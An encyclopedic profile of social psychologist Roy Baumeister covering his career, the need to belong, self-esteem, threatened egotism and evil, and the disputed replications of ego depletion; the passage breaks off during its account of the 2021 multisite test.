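# Roy F. Baumeister: social psychologist of self-control, the self and evil

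## Who is Roy Baumeister, and how did his career develop?

Roy F. Baumeister (born 1953) is an American social psychologist. Since the 1970s he has studied the self, meaning how people see themselves, how they control themselves and what they need from other people. His most famous idea is ego depletion, the proposal that exerting self-control leaves a person less able or willing to exert more. It was one of social psychology's most celebrated ideas for years, but since about 2015 psychologists have argued over whether the effect exists. He also co-wrote an influential paper on the need to belong, and has written books on evil, willpower and free will. He first advocated self-esteem and later became a prominent sceptic of it. In a short 2015 essay, he argued that thinking machines are not dangerous, because they don't want anything.

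### From Princeton to Queensland

Baumeister entered Princeton in 1970 and began in mathematics. He spent 1971–72 at the University of Heidelberg, where he took up philosophy and started reading Freud. According to Matter's magazine profile *The Man Who Destroyed America's Ego* (2014), Freud interested him because he treated the origin of people's ideas of right and wrong as something to investigate. Baumeister switched to psychology, wrote an undergraduate thesis on how people react when someone publicly challenges their self-esteem, and received his A.B. in 1974.

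He went on to Duke, where he joined the laboratory of the social psychologist Edward E. Jones and took an M.A. in 1976. When Jones moved to Princeton, Baumeister went with him and finished his PhD there in 1978. In *Baumeister, Roy F* (2017), an encyclopedia entry he wrote about himself, he calls this training narrow, with little beyond experiments in social psychology. His professors mostly looked down on the study of personality, but he included some of it in his dissertation on self-presentation, the ways people manage how they come across to others.

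The job market was bleak, and he counted himself lucky to get a postdoctoral year in sociology at Berkeley (1978–79). Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland then hired him as an assistant professor. He stayed until 2003, becoming a full professor in 1989 and taking an endowed chair in 1992. The University of Bamberg's *Prof Dr Roy F. Baumeister* lists his periods elsewhere during those years: Texas in 1986–87, the Max Planck Institute in Munich in 1991, Virginia in 1993–94, and Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in 2001–02. He built his career at Case Western on laboratory work, but found that the questions he cared about did not fit into experiments, and increasingly turned to literature reviews and books.

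In 2003 he moved to Florida State University for more money and resources and, he says, for the chance to build a strong PhD programme. (His *Curriculum Vitae* (Baumeister, 2017) dates the move to 2002 but also lists him at Case Western until 2003.) In 2016 he became a professor at the University of Queensland in Australia.

Baumeister has retired from his chairs at the University of Queensland and Florida State University. The University of Queensland's *Emeritus Professor Roy Baumeister* lists him as emeritus there in 2026, and his publisher describes him as emeritus at Florida State. He was president of the International Positive Psychology Association, a society for research on well-being, until 2025, and remains on its board as past president until 2027. His own website still calls him president. The association's *Board of Directors* also lists him in 2026 as affiliated with Florida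 State and with Bamberg in Germany.

Three other affiliations may no longer be current, since none appears in the association's 2026 biography. In 2023 Baumeister was spending several months a year at Constructor University in Bremen as a Mercator Fellow, a visiting post funded by the German Research Foundation. His website also includes Harvard and the coaching company BetterUp in a list headed "as of 2023".

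### How he works

Baumeister usually reads widely in other people's research, looks for a pattern that specialists have missed, proposes a broad theory to explain it, and then tests parts of the theory with students and colleagues. *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, his guest post for the newsletter Unsafe Science, describes how he did this with self-control. In the 1980s, some of the researchers he most respected were saying that self-regulation (changing one's own thoughts, feelings or actions to meet a standard) was the basis of the whole self. So he spent "a year or so" reading studies of it, noticed that control seemed to get worse with continued use, and guessed that it ran on some kind of energy. His PhD students ran experiments only after that.

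Working this way can reveal what several literatures have in common, which someone who reads only one of them would miss. It also has a weakness that matters a good deal later in his career: a pattern in published studies is only as sound as the studies, and the first people to test the resulting theory usually work for the person who proposed it.

Baumeister traces his preference for ideas others haven't explored to his schooldays. His mother was a teacher who found it dull to mark papers that all made the same points, so he learned to guess what the other pupils would write and write something else. He tells this story in *Inner Processes Serve Interpersonal Functions* (2016), where he applies the same habit to his field. When he started graduate school, social psychologists mostly explained what happens between people by what happens inside them. He tried the reverse idea, that much of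 what happens inside people may be there because of what happens between them.

Former students and colleagues give a similar picture in the tributes on the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Roy F. Baumeister* page, although tributes are unlikely to include criticism. Kathleen Vohs, a postdoctoral researcher with him and later his most frequent co-author on self-control, recalls that he asked her in a queue at an amusement park what she knew besides psychology. Astrid Schütz, who joined him in 1993, remembers his view that researchers should choose a method to suit the question. She and Baumeister analysed people's written stories about their own lives at a time when many researchers worked only in the laboratory.

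One of Baumeister's less successful ideas was "metatraits", which he proposed in the late 1980s with Dianne Tice, another long-standing collaborator. They argued that some people lack a given personality trait altogether, which is different from having a low or middling level of it. Suppose two people fill in a ten-question scale running from 1 to 5. One answers 3 every time, and the other answers 1 to half the questions and 5 to the rest. Both total 30, so standard scoring treats them as identical, but the scale may describe only the first of them. Baumeister and Tice published several studies in which predictions about a trait came out more clearly among people with consistent answers. Critics replied that everybody has every trait, just as everybody has a height, and the debate turned to the statistics of measurement. Baumeister admits that he lacked the expertise to argue about those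 statistics, and he dropped the work, though he still thinks the idea deserves another look.

### The self as the common thread

Baumeister has studied a wide range of subjects, but by his own account he had a loose plan. Early on, he was "casting about for a theme" and chose the self, which was in fashion among both hippies and researchers. Three books show how his understanding of the self changed.

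In *Identity: Cultural Change and the Struggle for Self* (1986) he approached the self through history, asking why modern people have to work out who they are when birth and rank once largely decided this. *Escaping the Self* (1991) is about the wish to escape self-awareness, which is unpleasant when people have fallen short of some standard. Baumeister argued that drinking, masochism and some spiritual practices relieve this discomfort by narrowing attention to the present moment, where people have less about themselves to judge. He used this theory to explain behaviour that looks self-destructive without assuming that people want to be harmed. Todd Heatherton, then a graduate student, heard him lecture on suicide and masochism as forms of escape and remarked that the theory might fit binge eating. Baumeister proposed on the spot that they write the paper, and *Psychological Bulletin* published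 it.

By *The Cultural Animal* (2005), Baumeister saw the self as a means of taking part in culture, with its language, shared knowledge, division of labour and trade. He argued that humans survive and reproduce through culture, and that evolution shaped the human mind for it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Remarkable Human Self* reports a 2013 lecture in which he summarised the theory. He argued that the self is real even though neuroscientists find no central controller in the brain, because it is a link between an animal body and a social system rather than a part of the anatomy. It can reflect on itself, it exists as a partner and group member, and it makes choices and exerts control. A newborn baby has an identity, with a name and a family, but must spend years learning to use it.

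His evidence for that last point was a 1989 study in which he asked hundreds of children aged 2 to 15 about their favourite games. The youngest liked playing house or dolls, which only requires them to hold a role. Children of about eight preferred tag and similar games, in which players swap roles and follow rules. Older ones chose games such as baseball and chess, which have fixed, complicated roles and in which skill matters more. This progression fits the theory, but Baumeister saw the connection only years after collecting the data, so the study illustrates his account of the self and does not test it.

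In *The Self Explained*, Baumeister (2021) brought his research together in 28 short chapters. He presents self-control, belonging and free will as things a creature needs to live in a culture.

### Standing and output

In 2013 the Association for Psychological Science gave him its William James Fellow Award, a lifetime honour. In its citation, the association called him "a rare generalist" and said that later research had borne out his once-controversial hypotheses, though it wrote this before the main replication failures. In 2023 the Society for Experimental Social Psychology gave him its Distinguished Scientist Award.

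Counts of his publications vary with what they include. The University of Queensland lists 461 journal articles, 123 book chapters and 12 books, with the books all dating from 2005 or later. His website gives a total of over 700 works, including more than 40 books.

In his thirties Baumeister predicted that working on so many topics would win him fewer prizes, because specialists would each know only part of his work, but more influence in the end. He considers both predictions correct, citing a Google Scholar count that had passed 100,000 citations by about 2017. The evidence for the prediction about influence is stronger than for the one about prizes. He writes that he received no awards until he was nearly 60, but his own CV lists a national psychology award for work in the media in 1987 and a distinguished service award in 2007, when he was 54.

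### Sex differences, and a retraction

Baumeister's most disputed work outside self-control concerns sexuality. He concluded that men on average want sex more than women do, that culture and circumstance shape women's desires more than men's (he called this "erotic plasticity"), and that women themselves do much to suppress female sexuality. With Vohs he tied these claims together in sexual economics theory, which treats heterosexual relations as a market in which men offer women commitment, money or attention for sex, and women as a group gain by keeping it scarce. Laurie Rudman and Janell Fetterolf challenged the theory in 2014, questioning whether women really regard sex as a female commodity. Vohs and Baumeister replied in 2015 that the critics had misrepresented it, a charge they put in the title of their paper. The two sides may partly have been arguing about different things, since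 a market can work as economists describe even if the people in it would reject the description. But if attitudes cannot count against the theory, its supporters have to show that the bargaining occurs in what couples do. Baumeister seems to have felt that his ideas about sexuality were poorly received, and in 2011 he contributed a chapter on the opposition to them to a volume in which prominent social psychologists described their "most unloved work".

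In June 2020 Baumeister and four co-authors asked *Psychological Science* to retract an article published that January. They had reported that declining religiosity was associated with rising homicide rates only in countries with relatively low average IQ. *Retraction of "Declines in Religiosity Predict Increases in Violent Crime"*, by the journal's editor, Patricia Bauer, gave their reasons: the national IQ data came from unrepresentative samples, many of the homicide figures were estimates rather than counts, and the reported effects disappeared when Baumeister and his co-authors reanalysed the data without those estimates.

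### Four research terms

The disputes over his other findings depend on a few technical ideas. An *effect size* measures how big a difference is. The usual measure, d, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If rested people solve 12 puzzles on average, tired people solve 10, and the standard deviation is 4, then d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A result is statistically significant, by the common standard, if chance would produce a result at least that large less than one time in twenty when there is no real effect. With enough participants, even a tiny effect can meet this standard.

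A *meta-analysis* pools the results of many studies into one estimate, normally giving more weight to the more precise ones. The analyst can only include studies they can find. Studies that find no effect often go unpublished, which makes the average of the rest too high.

*Preregistration* deals with a different problem. Researchers who have seen their data can innocently choose the outcome measure or statistical test that gives the more exciting answer. Researchers preregister a study by publicly committing to its methods and analysis before collecting data, so readers can check afterwards whether they kept to the plan.

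In a *multi-lab replication*, many laboratories run the same experiment to a shared plan and pool their results, including those from laboratories that find no effect. This gives a far larger sample than a single team could manage. The drawback is that every laboratory has to use the same procedure, so it must suit them all. If the procedure fails to put participants into the state the theory is about, we learn little about the theory from a null result, and critics and defenders can disagree for years over whether the procedure failed in this way.

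## What did he conclude about belonging, self-esteem and evil?

Much of Baumeister's work in the 1990s grew out of his early idea that people's inner lives serve their relationships. He concluded that people need a few lasting relationships almost as badly as food. He also came to think that high self-esteem more often results from success than causes it, and that most cruelty has ordinary motives, including wounded pride.

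### The need to belong

Baumeister set out his view of belonging in *The Need to Belong*, a long literature review written with Mark Leary, a social psychologist then at Wake Forest University. Baumeister and Leary (1995) proposed that all people have a drive to form and keep at least a small number of lasting, caring relationships. People need frequent, pleasant contact with a few others, and this contact has to take place within a stable bond in which each cares about the other's welfare. Frequent contact with friendly strangers is therefore not enough, nor is a close bond with a brother one never sees.

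The idea was not new, as they acknowledged. Abraham Maslow had put love and belonging in the middle of his hierarchy of needs, but without offering any data or reviewing anyone else's. Baumeister and Leary wanted to check the claim against evidence, so they first had to say what makes a motive fundamental. They decided that it should:

- work in almost any setting, unless conditions are very bad
- affect people's emotions
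- affect what they think about
- do lasting harm when it goes unmet
- make people seek satisfaction, ease off once they have enough, and accept substitutes
- exist in everyone
- not derive from some other motive
- influence many kinds of behaviour
- help to explain patterns outside psychology, for example in history or economics

People who don't get something they want are unhappy for a while, but those deprived of something they need suffer lasting harm and become ill or stop coping.

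Baumeister and Leary cited a summer camp study from the 1950s in which boys who had never met became fiercely loyal to groups in which researchers had placed them at random. They also noted that married people die at lower rates than single, divorced or widowed people, but this evidence is weaker than it looks, since healthy people may also find it easier to marry and stay married. They said their theory would be refuted if many people lived happy, healthy lives in isolation, or if many felt nothing when they were about to lose a relationship. But they also suggested that the desires for power, achievement and approval might all partly serve belonging, which makes the theory harder to refute because less behaviour can count against it.

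The closest rival to their theory was attachment theory, which the British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed to explain the tie between infants and their mothers. In his early work Bowlby derived adult attachments from that tie, so that a person's loyalty to a church or an employer was really an attachment to its leader. Baumeister and Leary thought the need to belong could be directed at anyone. If so, a new friend or spouse can eventually replace a lost one, and the main obstacle is the time it takes to build intimacy. Unlike attachment theorists, they also thought a person could satisfy the need without family or close relationships. They imagined a young man who has neither but is content because he is deeply involved in a radical political movement.

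### What exclusion does to people

Surveys of lonely people can't show whether loneliness caused their problems or followed from them. Baumeister and Jean Twenge, then a postdoctoral researcher in his laboratory, avoided this problem by excluding people at random. In one experiment, which they published with Tice and Tanja Stucke in 2001, a few dozen undergraduates met in small groups, learned each other's names and talked for about 15 minutes. Each then privately named the two people they would most like to work with. The experimenter ignored the answers and told each student, at random, either that everyone had chosen them or that nobody had. Each student then played a reaction-time game against someone from outside the group. The winner of a round could blast the loser with unpleasant noise. The rejected students set higher noise levels than the accepted ones, even though their opponent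 had done nothing to them.

The sample was so small that the size of the difference is uncertain. The result also fitted poorly with the 1995 theory. Baumeister and Leary had expected excluded people to feel bad and look for new company, but mood did not explain the students' aggression, and attacking a stranger is unlikely to lead to friendship. Jon Maner, Baumeister and two colleagues partly explained this in 2007. Across six experiments, excluded people were keener than others to make new friends and work with them. They showed no such interest in the people who had rejected them, or in strangers they did not expect to meet face to face, like the opponent in the earlier noise game.

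### Where the theory stands

Most psychologists now accept the general claim. Leary and Gabriel (2022), in *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging*, trace the wider interest in the subject to the 1995 paper, and Gabriel and Schneider (2024), in *The Need for Social Embeddedness*, report that it has been cited more than 30,000 times. They object that the paper, and most research after it, focused on bonds between two people, although people also need to feel part of something larger. The contented young radical arguably fits this wider version better than he fits Baumeister and Leary's two conditions.

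In *The Need to Belong* (2021), the educational psychologist Kelly-Ann Allen and her colleagues assessed the theory's relevance to education. They concluded that a sense of belonging at school has strong short- and long-term implications for students' well-being and results. Their assessment is friendly, as it includes an interview with Baumeister and Leary about their own paper. In another review that year, Allen and different colleagues argued that, besides wanting to belong, people need social skills, opportunities and the perception that others accept them.

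Baumeister returned to the subject in 2026 with Tice, Bushman and Michaela Bibby of Harvard, in a review of more than 1,000 studies comparing meetings in person with meetings on screen. According to *Alone Together*, an article from BYU, Tice's university, they found that technology allows some contact that would not otherwise happen, but that people feel less connected and think less actively on screen than in the same room. If that is right, frequent video calls may meet the condition of regular contact but give people less of what they want from it. The review compared the quality of interactions, though, so it would take a different kind of study to find out whether people who socialise mainly through screens suffer the lasting harm that defines an unmet need.

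### Is self-esteem a cause or a result?

In the 1980s and 1990s, many American schools tried to raise pupils' self-esteem, hoping for better marks and less drug use, crime and teenage pregnancy. Baumeister had once shared this hope. In 2003 he published a review of the evidence with Jennifer Campbell, Joachim Krueger and Vohs that did a lot to end the enthusiasm.

They gave most weight to studies with objective measures, since people with high self-esteem tend to rate everything about themselves highly. Such people say they are good-looking, but when others judge their photographs, the connection between self-esteem and looks almost disappears. The most useful studies of school performance tested the same pupils more than once. One followed over 23,000 American pupils from tenth to twelfth grade. Self-esteem in tenth grade only weakly predicted achievement two years later. Achievement in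 tenth grade was a slightly better, but still weak, predictor of later self-esteem. The study therefore suggests that self-esteem does little for schoolwork, but it is weaker evidence that doing well at school raises self-esteem much.

In the review, Baumeister and his co-authors did find that people with high self-esteem are happier, more willing to speak up in groups, and sometimes more persistent after failure. But they found no sign that high self-esteem stops young people from smoking, drinking, taking drugs or having sex early, and they saw no case for raising it in schools for its own sake. Baumeister also helped test the effect of bolstering students' self-esteem in an experiment led by Donelson Forsyth and published in 2007. Students who were doing badly in a psychology course received review questions by email every week. Some also received messages meant to protect their sense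 of self-worth, and those students ended up with worse results.

Orth and Robins (2022), in *Is High Self-Esteem Beneficial?*, revisited the question using two more decades of research, including several meta-analyses. They concluded that high self-esteem does help people in their relationships, at school and work, and in their mental and physical health, and that it is associated with less antisocial behaviour. They relied heavily on studies that follow people for years and allow for how well each person was doing at the start. Krueger, Baumeister and Vohs published a sceptical reply in the same journal, and Orth and Robins answered it.

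The two sides disagree partly about how much to infer from studies that measure self-esteem without trying to change it. Loving parents, for example, might explain both a teenager's high self-esteem and their good friendships ten years later, and statistical controls only remove the influences that researchers have thought of or can model. The two sides can also agree on the size of an effect but disagree about whether it matters, since one too small to justify a school programme might add up over a lifetime. A 2026 meta-analysis of more than 86,000 people found that higher self-esteem predicted better relationships, and vice versa. So self-esteem is probably a cause of good relationships as well as a result, contrary to the simplest version of Baumeister's view. But this does not support the programmes he criticised, which tried to raise self-esteem through praise and hoped that achievement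 would follow.

### Threatened egotism

Before the 2003 review, Baumeister had already argued that thinking well of oneself could be dangerous. In 1996 he, Laura Smart and Joseph Boden reviewed research on murder, assault, rape, domestic violence and gangs. The violent people in these studies more often thought themselves superior, and turned violent when someone disputed it. The review found little support for the usual view that violent people secretly have a low opinion of themselves. According to the theory of threatened egotism, a person who hears an unwelcome judgement can either accept it, think less of themselves and feel sad, or reject it and get angry with whoever delivered it. People with an inflated view of themselves hear more such judgements and have more to lose by accepting them.

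Baumeister made the case to general readers in *Violent Pride*, published in Scientific American. Some of his evidence was weak. He pointed out that men have higher self-esteem than women and are more violent, and that depressed people have lower self-esteem and are less violent, but these groups differ in many other ways. A study by Michael Kernis was more informative. Kernis measured people's self-esteem several times to see how much it varied. People with high but unstable self-esteem reported the most hostility, those with high and stable self-esteem reported the least, and those with low self-esteem fell in between. Average self-esteem scores alone would not distinguish the most hostile group from the least hostile.

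Bushman and Baumeister tested the theory in 1998, in two studies with 540 students. They measured self-esteem and narcissism, meaning a grandiose view of oneself, a sense of entitlement and a craving for admiration. Each student wrote a short essay, which a supposed partner either praised or called one of the worst they had ever read. The student then played the reaction-time game against this partner or, in some cases in the second study, against an innocent third person. Students could blast their opponent with noise from 60 decibels, about as loud as conversation, to 105, about as loud as a chainsaw. Self-esteem made no difference to the noise level they chose. Narcissists whose partner had insulted them were by far the most aggressive, but only toward that partner and not toward the third person.

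Researchers have used this game in many experiments, and the psychologist Malte Elson later counted more than 150 different ways they had turned its noise settings into a score. With so many options, researchers could choose a score that favors their hypothesis. Giving someone a burst of noise is also very different from the murders and assaults in the 1996 review.

Other psychologists still defended the older view. *Low Self-Esteem Is Related to Aggression, Antisocial Behavior, and Delinquency* (2005), by Brent Donnellan and colleagues, reported three studies of adolescents and students in the United States and New Zealand. Those with low self-esteem behaved worse, whether they, their parents or their teachers reported the behaviour. In response, Bushman, Baumeister and colleagues reanalysed the 1998 data and ran new studies for *Looking again, and harder, for a link between low self-esteem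 and aggression*, and again found more aggression among people high in narcissism.

A meta-analysis in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* has now found evidence against both camps. Dolan (2026), in *Aggressive people tend to have lower self-esteem*, reports that Jasmin Aebi of the University of Bern and her colleagues combined 47 samples totalling 40,688 people, with average ages at the start between 9 and 25. At any one time, more aggressive people tended to have lower self-esteem, which contradicts Baumeister's impression that aggressive people usually think highly of themselves. But neither low nor high self-esteem predicted who would become more aggressive over the following months. If anything, people who had lashed out in anger thought slightly less of themselves afterwards. Aebi's team used a statistical model that separates changes within a person from stable differences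 between people. This removes the influence of fixed background factors such as genes or early upbringing, but Dolan mentions that if self-esteem has a lasting influence on temperament, the model may remove that too.

These results count against any general claim about "the dark side of high self-esteem", a phrase from the subtitle of the 1996 paper. They provide little evidence about whether narcissists attack people who insult them. Bushman and Baumeister had themselves found ordinary self-esteem irrelevant to aggression, and a yearly survey of how often teenagers hit or insult others can't show how one of them reacts in the minutes after a humiliation. *No Evidence for Self-Esteem Effects on Aggression* (2026) is slightly more relevant because it took narcissism into account. It followed 674 Mexican-origin families and again found no effect of self-esteem, with or without adjusting for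 narcissism. But it tested whether narcissism hides an effect of self-esteem, and did not involve insulting anyone.

The claim about narcissism has held up better. In 2021 Sophie Kjærvik and Bushman pooled 437 studies and found a correlation of 0.26 between narcissism and aggression, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The link was stronger after provocation (PsyPost, *Narcissistic individuals have thin skins and are especially aggressive when provoked*, 2021). Zhang and Zhu, in *Relationship between narcissism and aggression* (2021), pooled 177 samples with 73,687 people and also found a positive link, which did not vary by culture. The link was stronger for covert narcissism, which is insecure and touchy, than for the openly boastful kind. This fits the idea that threats to the ego cause aggression, but it fits less well with Baumeister's picture of the aggressor as someone who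 sincerely thinks highly of himself.

### Evil

In *Evil* (1997), Baumeister extended the argument to torture, terrorism, war and genocide. He began with what he called the myth of pure evil, familiar from films and wartime propaganda, in which wrongdoers harm innocent people for pleasure, belong to the other side and have always been that way. Real perpetrators seldom recognise themselves in this myth, because most believe they had a good reason, or at least an excuse.

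He had found a mild version of this disagreement in a 1990 study with Arlene Stillwell and Sara Wotman, which asked people to write one true story about being angered by someone and another about angering someone else. When people wrote as victims, they tended to describe the other person's behaviour as senseless, start the story well before the incident, and say that the harm was still going on. When the same people wrote as perpetrators, they gave understandable reasons for what they did and treated it as a single event that was now over. Since everyone wrote both kinds of story, the contrast can't be due to victims and perpetrators being different sorts of people. But people might have chosen different sorts of incident for the two stories, so in 1997 Stillwell and Baumeister gave everyone the same story to retell from one side or the other. Both sides distorted it to about the same extent.

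Baumeister used the term "magnitude gap" for the fact that the victim nearly always loses more than the perpetrator gains. A thief who breaks a car window to steal a radio, for example, may sell it for a fraction of what the owner pays to replace it and repair the window. The gap helps to explain why revenge escalates, since an act that one side considers fair retaliation looks like a new outrage to the other. Baumeister thought that anyone who wants to know why people do terrible things has to take the perpetrator's view into account, but he did not conclude that this view was morally as good as the victim's.

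He traced violence to four roots. Some people use violence for gain, as robbers do, and many others turn to it out of threatened egotism. Idealists kill because they believe a noble end requires it. Baumeister considered them especially dangerous because they can feel obliged to carry on when a robber would stop. The last root, sadistic pleasure, is the only one that resembles the myth of pure evil, and he thought it was rare. Most people who kill or torture are sickened at first. He suggested that the body counters this distress with a pleasant rebound, and that as the distress fades with repetition, a few people come to enjoy what they do. He may have underestimated how many people enjoy cruelty from the start. In 2013 Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus found that ordinary students who scored high on a sadism questionnaire would do a boring task for the chance to blast an innocent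 opponent with noise.

Greed, pride and conviction are far more common than violence, so Baumeister needed to explain why people usually hold back. His answer was self-control, which he would soon describe as a limited energy. He argued that the four roots give people a motive for violence, and that they act on it when their restraint fails, because they are enraged or drunk, or because a leader or group has told them the usual rules don't apply.

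This account of the trigger is open to a serious objection. In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argued that most people who commit violence feel that it is morally right, or even their duty. Their examples included honour killings, beatings meant to discipline children, and feuds. If they are right, moral conviction motivates far more violence than Baumeister's single category of idealism suggests, and many perpetrators are not losing control at all. Some have to overcome their own reluctance. Baumeister's own examples of planned robbery and organised mass murder raise the same problem, since both can take a great deal of discipline.

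David Chester, a psychologist at Virginia Commonwealth University who had long worked on the assumption that aggression is impulsive, has since come to a similar view. In VCU News' *New study from VCU finds aggression can arise from successful self-control* (2023), he says that self-control can restrain or assist aggression, depending on the person and the situation. He warns that programmes that teach violent people to control their impulses may make some of them less aggressive but others better at aggression.

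## Does willpower run out, and did the finding survive replication?

Baumeister had explained much violence as a failure of restraint, and by the mid-1990s he had a theory of why restraint fails. According to his strength model, self-control draws on a limited energy, as a muscle does, and using that energy results in ego depletion. Three decades of experiments suggest that a few minutes of self-control make little or no difference to what people do next, but that half an hour or more of hard mental work makes them somewhat worse at a second test of self-control.

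### Where the idea came from

Baumeister, Heatherton and Tice first published the idea in 1994. Some of the research behind it concerned navy sonar operators, who could not watch their screens indefinitely, even though a missed submarine might kill them. People who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both and became irritable with their families. Baumeister recalls that most theorists then compared the mind to a computer, so a theory about mental energy was very unfashionable. He chose the name "ego depletion" as a tribute to Freud, who thought the self was partly made of energy.

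Baumeister and his students tested the idea by giving people two seemingly unrelated tasks in a row. The first task required self-control for some participants but not for others. Everyone then did the same second task, which required self-control. If both tasks use one supply of energy, the people who had already used self-control should do worse on the second. Other theories predicted that they would do better, because if self-control were more like a mental program, the first task would have switched it on.

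Baumeister, Ellen Bratslavsky, Mark Muraven and Tice reported the best-known version in *Ego depletion* (1998). They asked 67 students to skip a meal and brought them one at a time into a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate cookies. Some students had to eat radishes and leave the chocolate alone, while others could eat the chocolate. A third group saw no food. All the students then tried to trace geometric figures without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice, which was impossible. The radish group gave up after 8.35 minutes on average, the chocolate group after 18.90 and the group without food after 20.86.

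That difference is very large for about five minutes of restraint, and each group had only about 22 people. In the paper's other experiments, people also did worse after making a meaningful personal choice or suppressing their emotions. Baumeister concluded that decisions and self-control use the same energy.

The theory reached a wide public in 2011 with *Willpower*, which Baumeister wrote with the journalist John Tierney. Part of its appeal was practical. If willpower is limited, people should avoid making several resolutions at once or facing temptation at the end of a hard day.

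### From an exhausted resource to a conserved one

An early problem for the first version of the theory was that supposedly depleted people could still perform well when offered a good incentive, although they did even worse afterwards. Baumeister decided that they were saving their remaining energy rather than running out of it. He later learned that muscles behave similarly. Tired people can exert as much strength as when they were fresh if they are paid to, but they are then more tired than before.

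In 2007 Matthew Gailliot, Baumeister and others proposed that the energy was glucose, the sugar in the blood. They reported that a sugary drink restored self-control, while an artificially sweetened one did not. But Christopher Beedie and Andrew Lane pointed out in 2012 that the body has plenty of glucose left even after severe exertion. Other researchers reported that people improved after rinsing their mouths with a glucose solution, which could hardly have refuelled the brain. The glucose studies may also be unreliable. In *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?*, Neuroskeptic mentions a 2016 analysis that found signs of bias in the published research on whether glucose reverses depletion.

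Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Strength Model of Self-Regulation as Limited Resource*, abandoned the idea that the brain runs out of fuel and turned to a theory of physical exhaustion, in which a "central governor" in the brain makes people feel tired long before their muscles fail. Daniel Evans and two colleagues had applied this theory to self-control. On their account, the governor can't measure how much glucose is left, because the body stores it in many places. It only detects that some has been used, perhaps from the by-products of burning it, and makes people cut back. People can override it given a good enough reason.

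This version fits the evidence on incentives and glucose much better, but it is harder to test, because reluctance to use energy one still has looks a lot like a loss of motivation, which some of Baumeister's rivals had proposed. Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel argued in 2012 that people who have exerted themselves care less about what they ought to do and more about what they would enjoy. Two years earlier, Veronika Job, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton had reported that depletion affects only people who believe willpower is limited. This mindset theory became well known, although Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023), in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, note that the original experiment had only 60 participants and shaky statistics.

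### How large was the effect?

All these theories assumed there was an effect to explain. In 2010 the psychologist Martin Hagger and three colleagues pooled 198 tests from 83 studies and estimated d at 0.62, a medium-sized effect. Evan Carter and Michael McCullough then reanalysed the same studies and argued that the true figure might be zero. Leaving out unpublished studies inflates the results of small studies most, and they used this pattern to estimate the average without the bias. In 2015 they and two colleagues ran a new meta-analysis that included unpublished work. According to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, they found a reliable effect on only one kind of outcome, standardised test scores.

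Baumeister and Vohs thought this was implausible. They argued that if the true effect were zero, chance should produce as many studies in which depletion improves performance as studies in which it harms it, and journals would be eager to publish the surprising ones. Almost none exist. But a researcher who expects depletion and finds the opposite may well decide that the experiment went wrong and leave it unpublished, or switch to an outcome measure that shows the expected effect. Inzlicht and two colleagues also argued that the corrections alone could not settle whether the effect was zero. A multi-lab replication avoids much of this argument.

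### The 2016 replication

*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, published by Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues in 2016, was the first such test of depletion. Across 23 laboratories and 2,141 people, the effect size was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. All but one of the laboratories had predicted at least a small effect.

They used a method Chandra Sripada, Daniel Kessler and John Jonides published in 2014. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource* describes the tasks. Participants watched words on a screen and pressed a button whenever a word contained the letter "e". Those in the depletion group were told not to press it if the "e" was near another vowel. Everyone then saw sets of three digits and pressed the key for the odd one out, which was harder when the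 digit's position conflicted with its value.

The two sides still disagree about who chose this method. Hagger and Chatzisarantis wrote in their report that they had acted on Baumeister's recommendation. Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, replied that Baumeister had first suggested several well-tested procedures, but the organisers rejected them all because they wanted computer tasks that did not depend on language or culture. When talks stalled, Baumeister and Vohs passed along the Sripada study because it met the requirements. They regarded their approval as "Sure, go ahead" rather than an endorsement, but conceded that perhaps they should have objected.

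In his later essay Baumeister is angrier. He says he knew nothing about the method when he passed it on, and that he "was being set up". Both sides agree, though, that he suggested the study after others had ruled out his first choices, and that he let the project go ahead. He is therefore partly responsible for the choice, but the task may still have been a poor one.

Baumeister's main objection to the task was that it left out a step. In the usual pencil-and-paper version, people first cross out every "e" on a page until this becomes a habit, and only then learn rules that make them resist it. Baumeister and Vohs argued that without the first step there is no impulse to override. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, answered that people working under time pressure do feel an urge to respond to any "e" they see.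 They added that earlier researchers had found depletion without the habit step, using tasks of about the same length. They considered the test fair but still believed that depletion was real and resembled mental fatigue, though they had doubts about brief laboratory tasks.

Baumeister also complains that the team used a stripped-down version of the original experiment. The team had developed that version in close consultation with Sripada and Kessler. But Sripada's team did point out that their own participants were paid members of the public who had swallowed either Ritalin or a placebo and then waited an hour, so they may have taken the tasks more seriously than students did.

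Baumeister's best evidence that the test did not work properly is a reanalysis of its data. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, found that the depletion group felt hardly more tired than the control group. Within the depletion group, people who reported putting in more effort did worse on the second task, but there was no such link in the control group. Baumeister takes this to mean that the theory held wherever the first task worked. He and Vohs said the link was with fatigue, but Dang found it only for effort, and not for fatigue, difficulty or frustration. People were also not randomly assigned to exert more effort, so those who struggled with the first task may simply have been more likely to struggle with the second.

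### Two more attempts

Dang, Barker and colleagues (2021), in *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, tried a different pair of tasks with 1,775 people in 12 laboratories. People first did the Stroop task, in which they name the ink colour of a word and ignore what it says, such as "red" printed in blue. They then did an antisaccade task, in which they look away from something that appears on the screen. The effect was statistically significant but small, with a d of 0.10, or 0.16 without people who might have been answering at random.

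Baumeister and Vohs had meanwhile promised a multi-lab test using procedures they trusted. Vohs and Schmeichel led the test and published it with colleagues in 2021 as *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. Baumeister was not an author. The team asked specialists in depletion to propose tasks and the participating laboratories to rate them. Hagger and Inzlicht took part. Independent analysts tested the main hypothesis before Vohs and Schmeichel saw any data.

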